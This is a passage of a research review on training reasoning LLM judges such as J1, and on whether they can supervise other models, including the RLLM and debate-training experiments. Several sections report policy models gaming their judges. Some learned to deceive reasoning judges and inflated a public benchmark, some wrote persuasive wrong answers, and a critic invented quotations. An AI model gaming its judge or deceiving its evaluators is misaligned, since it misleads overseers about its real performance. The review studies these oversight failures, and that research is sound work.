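The result, A_i, is the attempt's advantage. Suppose the judge makes eight attempts at a prompt and two earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. Training makes the words of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages. If seven attempts had been correct, each would have had an advantage of only about +0.38, and the wrong one would have had about −2.65. When all eight earn the same reward, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

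To keep one update from changing the model too much, GRPO maximises

min( ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i )

where ρ_i is the attempt's new probability divided by its old one. Once a correct attempt has become more than 1 + ε times as likely, raising it further brings no benefit. J1 used groups of five. The main difference from EvalPlanner is that GRPO keeps collecting fresh attempts from the model as it improves, whereas EvalPlanner collected them in two large batches.

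Neither reward depends on the quality of the reasoning. A judge that reasons badly but picks the right answer gets the same reward as one that reasons well and picks it. This is a milder form of the weakness in PRover's proofs, because the verdict comes after the reasoning and can depend on it, but training doesn't check that it does. Some of the reasoning is still useful to a reader. When J1 judged two solutions to a problem about the numbers 1 to 6, it worked out for itself that the sums of all two-number subsets total 105, then used this result to find an addition error in one solution.

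### Scores from comparisons

A developer may want a score for a single answer, but people find it hard to say whether an answer deserves a 6 or a 7. J1 learns to score answers using only labels that mark which of two answers is better. In training, the judge reasons about each answer in a pair and scores it from 0 to 10 without seeing the other. If the better answer gets the higher score, both attempts earn a reward of 1.

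J1 receives the reward whenever it scores the better answer higher, whether the scores are 7.5 and 6.0 or 2.1 and 2.0. The labels show which answer should score higher, but not how high either score should be or how large the gap should be, so a J1 score of 8 has no fixed meaning outside comparisons with J1's other scores. The model most often gave scores between 8 and 10, and its scores for the two answers were closer together when it judged them separately than when it saw both.

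The best version, J1-Qwen-32B-MultiTask, was trained on both kinds of task and can judge either way. It started from Qwen3-32B, which already wrote long chains of thought.

### How much did J1 improve?

The main test was PPE Correctness, which has 12,700 pairs of answers to questions with checkable solutions. Training raised Qwen3-32B's score from 66.5% to 76.8%, compared with 70.2% for the larger EvalPlanner-70B. That comparison overstates the benefit of reinforcement learning, because the two judges started from different models. With the same Llama model and data, J1-70B scored 72.9%, a gain of 2.7 points over EvalPlanner. At 8 billion parameters, the gain was 6.4 points, from 52.8% to 59.2%.

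The results over five benchmarks, in percent, were more modest:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-32B | J1-Qwen-32B-MultiTask | OpenAI's o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, both halves | 66.5 | 71.8 | 72.1 |
| RewardBench | 90.9 | 93.6 | 86.4 |
| RM-Bench | 88.1 | 90.3 | 86.1 |
| JudgeBench | 70.8 | 71.4 | 75.7 |
| FollowBenchEval | 70.0 | 77.1 | 66.8 |
| Average | 77.3 | 80.8 | 77.4 |

On JudgeBench, J1 gained 0.6 points, or about two of the 350 pairs, and still scored well below o3. FollowBenchEval, where J1 gained the most, tests whether an answer meets every stated constraint, such as a word limit. The RewardBench figure is slightly inflated because Whitehouse and colleagues used RewardBench to choose which version of the model to report.

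Written reasoning also contributes less to J1's improvement than these tables suggest. As a control, the researchers used the same pairs to train the same 8B Llama model as a scalar reward model, which outputs a number without any reasoning. On RewardBench, the untrained Llama scored 69.5%, the scalar model 82.6% and J1 85.7%, so most of the improvement there was possible without reasoning. Across all five benchmarks, J1 averaged 69.2% and the scalar model 66.6%.

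The form of the reasoning mattered even less. An 8B judge prompted to plan and then execute, as in EvalPlanner, averaged 62.1%, and one simply prompted to think averaged 61.8%. With reinforcement learning, EvalPlanner's structure no longer gave a clear advantage.

### What the labels can teach

The other half of PPE consists of real users' preferences between chatbot answers. If PPE's overall score is the plain average of its two halves, Qwen3-32B went from about 66.5% to 66.8% on this half, while gaining more than ten points on the half with checkable answers. J1-70B shows the same pattern, as does Self-Taught Evaluators, which gained a lot on RewardBench and little on MT-Bench.

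The way the pairs are made probably explains much of this. The maths pairs train a judge to find errors, and the WildChat pairs train it to detect answers to a different question. In the puzzle about the table, the bad answer restated premises the user had never given, so a judge could reject it without solving the puzzle. Neither method produces two answers that both address the question properly but differ in tact, depth or judgement, the qualities that often decide a user's preference. Some labels may also be wrong, because no one checks that the "better" answer to a WildChat prompt is good.

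The skills transfer to new subjects. J1's largest gain within PPE Correctness was on graduate-level science questions, from 53.6% to 68.6%, although neither source of training prompts focuses on them.

### Does J1 remove position bias?

The consistency reward and the pointwise judge, which Whitehouse and colleagues present as remedies for position bias, both help, but neither makes the verdict reliable. In an 8B test on PPE Correctness, training the judge on both response orders made no difference. Its verdict changed with the order in 36.8% of cases, compared with 36.7% when it trained on one order. The consistency reward reduced this to 28.7%, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy from 59.2% to 58.4%.

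The best J1 model still changes 17.0% of its pairwise verdicts when the two answers swap places. It judges about 76% of pairs correctly in either order, but only 67.0% correctly in both orders. The 32B version trained only on pairwise tasks changes fewer verdicts, 14.5%, although it is less accurate overall.

Pointwise judging avoids order effects because the judge scores each answer separately, but it can produce ties. The best model gave both answers the same score in 10.5% of cases. Its accuracy was 70.6%, which is higher than the pairwise judge's if a verdict has to hold in both orders, but lower if one order is enough. A tie is arguably the better failure because the user can see that the judge cannot separate the answers, while a single pairwise verdict doesn't show whether it would change if the answers were swapped.

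More computation resolves most ties. Averaging 32 scores per answer raised J1-70B's pointwise accuracy from 65.0% to 74.8%. Taking a majority vote over 32 pairwise verdicts raised its pairwise accuracy less, from 72.9% to 73.7%.

### Do other researchers find that reasoning helps?

The cleanest comparison from outside Saha's work is *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which switched the thinking mode of small Qwen3 models on and off. For the 4B model, thinking raised average accuracy on RewardBench by 10.5 points for less than twice the computation. The share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped rose from 83.4% to 91.3%. On safety questions, however, a detailed written rubric without thinking scored 95.3%, while thinking scored 87.7%. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on safety and on difficult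 chat questions even with thinking on.

Those models had already learned to reason. Asking an ordinary model to reason can backfire, as Huang, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Think-J*, a rival method from Alibaba. Their Llama3-8B judge fell from 68.8% to 58.8% on RewardBench when the prompt told it to reason first. Training its reasoning raised the score to 84.1%, but a classifier trained on the same human preferences reached 83.9% without writing any reasoning. With Qwen2.5-7B, the judge trained to reason clearly beat the classifier, 85.3% to 77.3%. Huang and colleagues also found that longer thinking did not necessarily improve accuracy. *RM-R1*, another reasoning judge presented at ICLR 2026, first learns to copy good chains of reasoning from other models and is then trained with reinforcement learning. It writes its own rubric for chat questions, and solves maths and coding problems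 itself before judging.

Even stronger models struggle to judge consistently. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had models compare every pair in both orders. When one model had written all six answers, so that they were close in quality, Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on 25.0% of pairs. People were inconsistent on 33.2% of a sample, but that figure includes ordinary disagreement because different people judged the two orders. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b helped only a little. Having a judge write one rubric per question and reuse it for every pair reduced inconsistency by 16.1%, which supports settling the criteria before looking at the answers, as Branch-Solve-Merge and EvalPlanner do. The study also tested two JudgeLRM judges trained with reinforcement learning,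 and found that the 7B version was more consistent than its starting model while the 3B version was less so.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, nearly repeated EvalPlanner's imitation experiment. Their Qwen3-14B judge scored 87.8% on RewardBench after learning from labels alone and 88.1% after learning from single chains of thought. Imitating written discussions among several models gave 89.5%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 91.3%. Specialised judges did not consistently beat general models, since a 70B DeepSeek-R1 model not specially trained as a judge outscored all the earlier specialised judges they tested on JudgeBench. Those judges did not include J1, and Qian and colleagues report that neither its code nor its trained weights are public, so testing it requires training a new copy from the published prompts and settings.

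## Can these judges supervise work that people cannot check?

In the J1 paper, Whitehouse and colleagues call evaluation the bottleneck on AI progress, but they do not present J1 as a method of scalable oversight. Saha does not appear to have published any view on oversight or AI risk. The closest statement is from a J1 co-author, Jason Weston, in a paper Saha did not co-write. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) argue for building AI that does research with people rather than AI that improves itself alone. They call scalable oversight "a related solution" to misalignment and list the reliability of models' judgements of their own work as an open problem.

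Other researchers treat building better judges as oversight work. Former Google DeepMind researchers founded the nonprofit Sampura Research to work on scalable oversight, and its first goal is to build them. Benchmark scores alone can't show how well J1-style judges would supervise other models. A judge that supervises another model supplies its training rewards, so the model also learns whatever the judge rewards by mistake.

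### Training a model with a J1 judge

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026), which Saha co-wrote, uses a J1-trained judge in this way. Its method, RLLM, trains a judge and then uses the judge's scores as rewards for another model, called the policy model. In the main experiment, the policy model was Qwen3-1.7B and the judge was Qwen3-32B.

In the first stage, the policy model wrote 16 answers to each maths problem, and a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled them right or wrong. This produced a balanced set of 18,774 examples. The judge reasoned about each answer, gave a verdict, and received a reward of 1 if the verdict matched the label.

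In the second stage, the policy model trained on 3,000 problems, making eight attempts at a time. The judge scored every attempt without seeing a reference answer, and GRPO made the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The researchers chose problems that were "hard to verify", meaning that a standard program could not check the final answer, often because it was an expression that can take many forms. A mathematician could still check these answers, so the experiment does not test the harder case that scalable oversight has to handle, in which people cannot check the work either.

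The table gives the policy model's average score on five maths competitions, in percent, after training with different judges.

| Source of the reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 35.20 |
| Best of three scalar reward models | 36.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained as a judge | 35.67 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained as a judge | 38.84 |
| Qwen3-1.7B with J1 training | 37.79 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained as a judge | 41.29 |
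| Qwen3-32B, untrained as a judge | 41.88 |
| Qwen3-32B with J1 training | 43.41 |

The J1 judge did better than GPT-OSS-120B, the source of its labels. It also did better than a program that checked answers against the correct ones, which was used to train a policy model on easier problems. That model reached 39.63%. J1's 1.5-point lead over the untrained Qwen3-32B is less secure, because most of it comes from one competition, HMMT 2024. Across the other four competitions, the average lead is only 0.3 points.

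High benchmark scores did not guarantee a useful reward. Skywork-Reward-V2, the best public reward model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, added less than a point to the policy model's score. Greater accuracy did not always help either. When Aggarwal and colleagues gave the J1 judge reference answers, its verdicts became about 10 points more accurate, but the policy model ended at 43.24%, practically the same score as without the reference answers.

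### A judge above the model, or below it?

Aggarwal and colleagues attribute much of RLLM's success to the generator-verifier gap, which is how much more capable the judge is than the model it judges. J1 training made the 32B judge about 10 points more accurate on the policy model's answers. The same training hardly changed the accuracy of a 1.7B judge, and the policy model did slightly worse with the trained 1.7B judge than with the untrained one.

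Scalable oversight requires weaker judges to supervise stronger models. If the supervised model is the most capable one available, there is no stronger judge to use, and the people in charge may be weaker still. RLLM's judge, by contrast, has about 19 times as many parameters as its policy model, and its labels come from an even larger model. RLLM can therefore be read as a way to transfer abilities from strong models to weaker ones. Saha's teaching experiments don't resolve this difficulty, because the weaker teacher that helped a stronger student had the correct answers.

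The best reply is that checking an answer can be easier than producing it. Finding the prime factors of a large number may take a very long time, but multiplying them together to check the result is quick. If much important work is like this, a judge can be weaker than the model it supervises. RLLM offers some support, since Qwen3-1.7B gained 3.6 points with an untrained copy of itself as the judge. Further training with just any reward would probably not have produced this gain, because Llama-3.1-8B and the scalar reward models added less than a point or lowered the score.

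How well the reply holds up depends on the task. As Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a judge that finds a flaw in a solution may still have to solve the problem itself, because flawed reasoning can lead to a right answer. Checking may also be easy for typical answers but harder during training, when a policy model tries many answers and learns to repeat the ones that score well, so it will tend to find and repeat errors that the judge misses.

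### How many errors can training tolerate?

The RLLM paper also includes an experiment on how a verifier's errors affect training. The verifier's task was easier than J1's, because it only had to decide whether a final answer was equivalent to a reference answer. Even so, Math-verify, a widely used checking program, failed to recognise that −4ni and −4in are the same.

Aggarwal and colleagues collected cases in which math-verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, and kept the 168 on which two human annotators agreed. On this deliberately hard set, general-verifier, a small model fine-tuned for the task, matched their verdict in 82.74% of cases, and GPT-OSS-120B did so in 95.24%.

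The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each verifier, on problems whose answers were equations, matrices and other mathematical objects. Before training, the model averaged 13.31% across maths and science benchmarks. Its average rose to 31.80% when GPT-OSS-120B was the verifier, but fell to 9.54% with general-verifier, even though general-verifier had been right in most of the hard cases.

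Math-verify raised the score to 16.30%, even though it agreed with people on only 5.95% of the hard set. That figure is a poor guide to its ordinary accuracy, because the set contained only cases where it disagreed with o3. The type of error may also matter, because rejecting a right answer withholds a reward, while accepting a wrong one trains the model to produce more like it. About 17% of the answers that general-verifier accepted in the test were wrong, compared with 3% for GPT-OSS-120B.

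On a different dataset, where most answers were plain numbers, the choice of verifier made little difference, with scores ranging from 28.67% to 30.45%. So verifier quality mattered most where answers were hardest to check, which is also where oversight would need a good verifier.

### What a model learns from a reasoning judge

The researchers measured RLLM's maths results against known answers, but they measured its results on open-ended requests by how often GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that such preferences can be badly misleading.

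Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, used GPT-OSS-120B as a "gold-standard" judge to stand in for the preferences the training was meant to satisfy. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 judges learned from about 164,000 of these scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning, then were trained by reinforcement learning to match its scores. The researchers used the small judges to train three policy models, then had the gold-standard judge assess the models' answers to held-out requests.

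With non-reasoning judges, all three policy models showed ordinary reward hacking, meaning they raised their reward without doing the task better. The small judges' scores approached the maximum while the gold-standard judge's scores fell. A larger judge delayed this but didn't prevent it.

With 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold-standard scores rose too, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found that the policy models had learned to deceive the judges. The deception still worked on the gold-standard judge after the researchers rewrote its instructions to counter it. It also worked on the public benchmark Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. A Llama-3.1-8B model trained this way beat Gemini 2.0 Flash there in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons and ranked above Gemini 2.5. The other two policy models did much worse on the benchmark, so the result depends partly on the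 starting model.

RLLM also used Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Nothing suggests that its models cheated, but a higher win rate on that benchmark can't rule out cheating.

Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone. This is closer to J1, which learns from labels by reinforcement learning and does not copy a stronger judge's reasoning. With these judges, the policy models went back to ordinary reward hacking. Beforehand, the two kinds of 4B reasoning judge had almost equal agreement scores, 85.10 and 85.94 out of 100. The comparison with J1 is imperfect because these judges learned to reproduce one model's scores on general requests, whereas RLLM's judge learned whether maths answers were right.

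RLLM's policy model improved on problems with known answers, so it wasn't just exploiting its judge's errors. But it trained for at most 1,000 steps with batches of 32, while Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps with batches of 1,024, and their policy models' gold-standard scores rose sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps. It is unknown how reliable a J1 judge would be if a policy model were trained against it that much.

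Liu and colleagues suggest combining several judges, among other remedies, but this may help less than one would expect from the number of judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli tested nine leading models on whether one sentence follows from another and found that together they gave only about as much information as two independent votes. Judges that make the same mistakes are also likely to share blind spots.

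### Giving the judge a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the Google DeepMind paper of the same name, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that a model trained strongly against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find the judge's flaws unless developers add a safeguard. They add an opponent as the safeguard, and the experiment also tests the case that RLLM's main results leave out, where the judge is weaker than the policy model.

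The policy model, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, answers a maths problem as the solver and argues that the solution is wrong as the critic. The judge, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The solver's reward r is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes accept the answer, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge never changes. Kenton and colleagues used the right answers only to measure the results.

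| How the policy model trained | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.74% |
| Right answers | 77.30% |

The judge could solve only 66.7% of these problems itself, and the policy model started slightly below that level. Even without a critic, training with this judge raised the policy model's accuracy above the judge's own. This supports the idea that checking answers is easier than producing them, and it is stronger evidence than anything in RLLM. But as training continued, the policy model learned to write persuasive wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell.

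With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak itself was only two points higher, which closes 45% of the gap to training on right answers:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45

The stability matters more than the two points, because developers without correct answers to check against can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they can't stop training at the best moment.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. A single critique then helped less, but when the solver could reply to the critic, accuracy was almost as high as the normal judge's with one critique. A longer exchange can apparently compensate for part of a judge's weakness.

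The critic can exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers then capped critiques at 50 to 150 words, which may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error. Against the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time. According to Kenton and colleagues, accuracy rose in that experiment, but the critic's exploitation of the judge got worse.

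Debate training has so far worked under fairly favourable conditions. The tasks were maths problems with definite answers, the judge and the policy model came from the same family, and the judge scored less than ten points below the policy model. Where correctness is a matter of opinion, a judge may be much worse at telling sound criticism from merely persuasive criticism. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect people to design the rules of the debate and audit the results, while the judge decides individual cases.

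### Judging newer models

A judge that works today may not work as well on answers from the next generation of models. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on pairs of maths answers from older, weaker models and then tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Every judge's position-consistent accuracy was lower on the newer answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points.

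Some of that drop could be because stronger models make subtler mistakes. To separate this from the effect of outdated training data, Singh and colleagues also trained judges on the newer answers and compared both sets on the same test. The retrained judges scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher, so outdated training data matters. The gains were small for judges that only imitated good judgements and larger for those trained with DPO.

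The study did not include judges trained by reinforcement learning, but RLLM's results suggest that J1 judges have the same weakness. When a 32B judge was trained on answers from Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-8B instead of the policy model, the policy model reached 41.08% and 40.41% respectively, below the 41.88% it reached with a judge that had no J1 training.

Retraining is a practical remedy for maths, where developers can label a new model's answers as right or wrong. They don't have such labels for work that nobody can check reliably.
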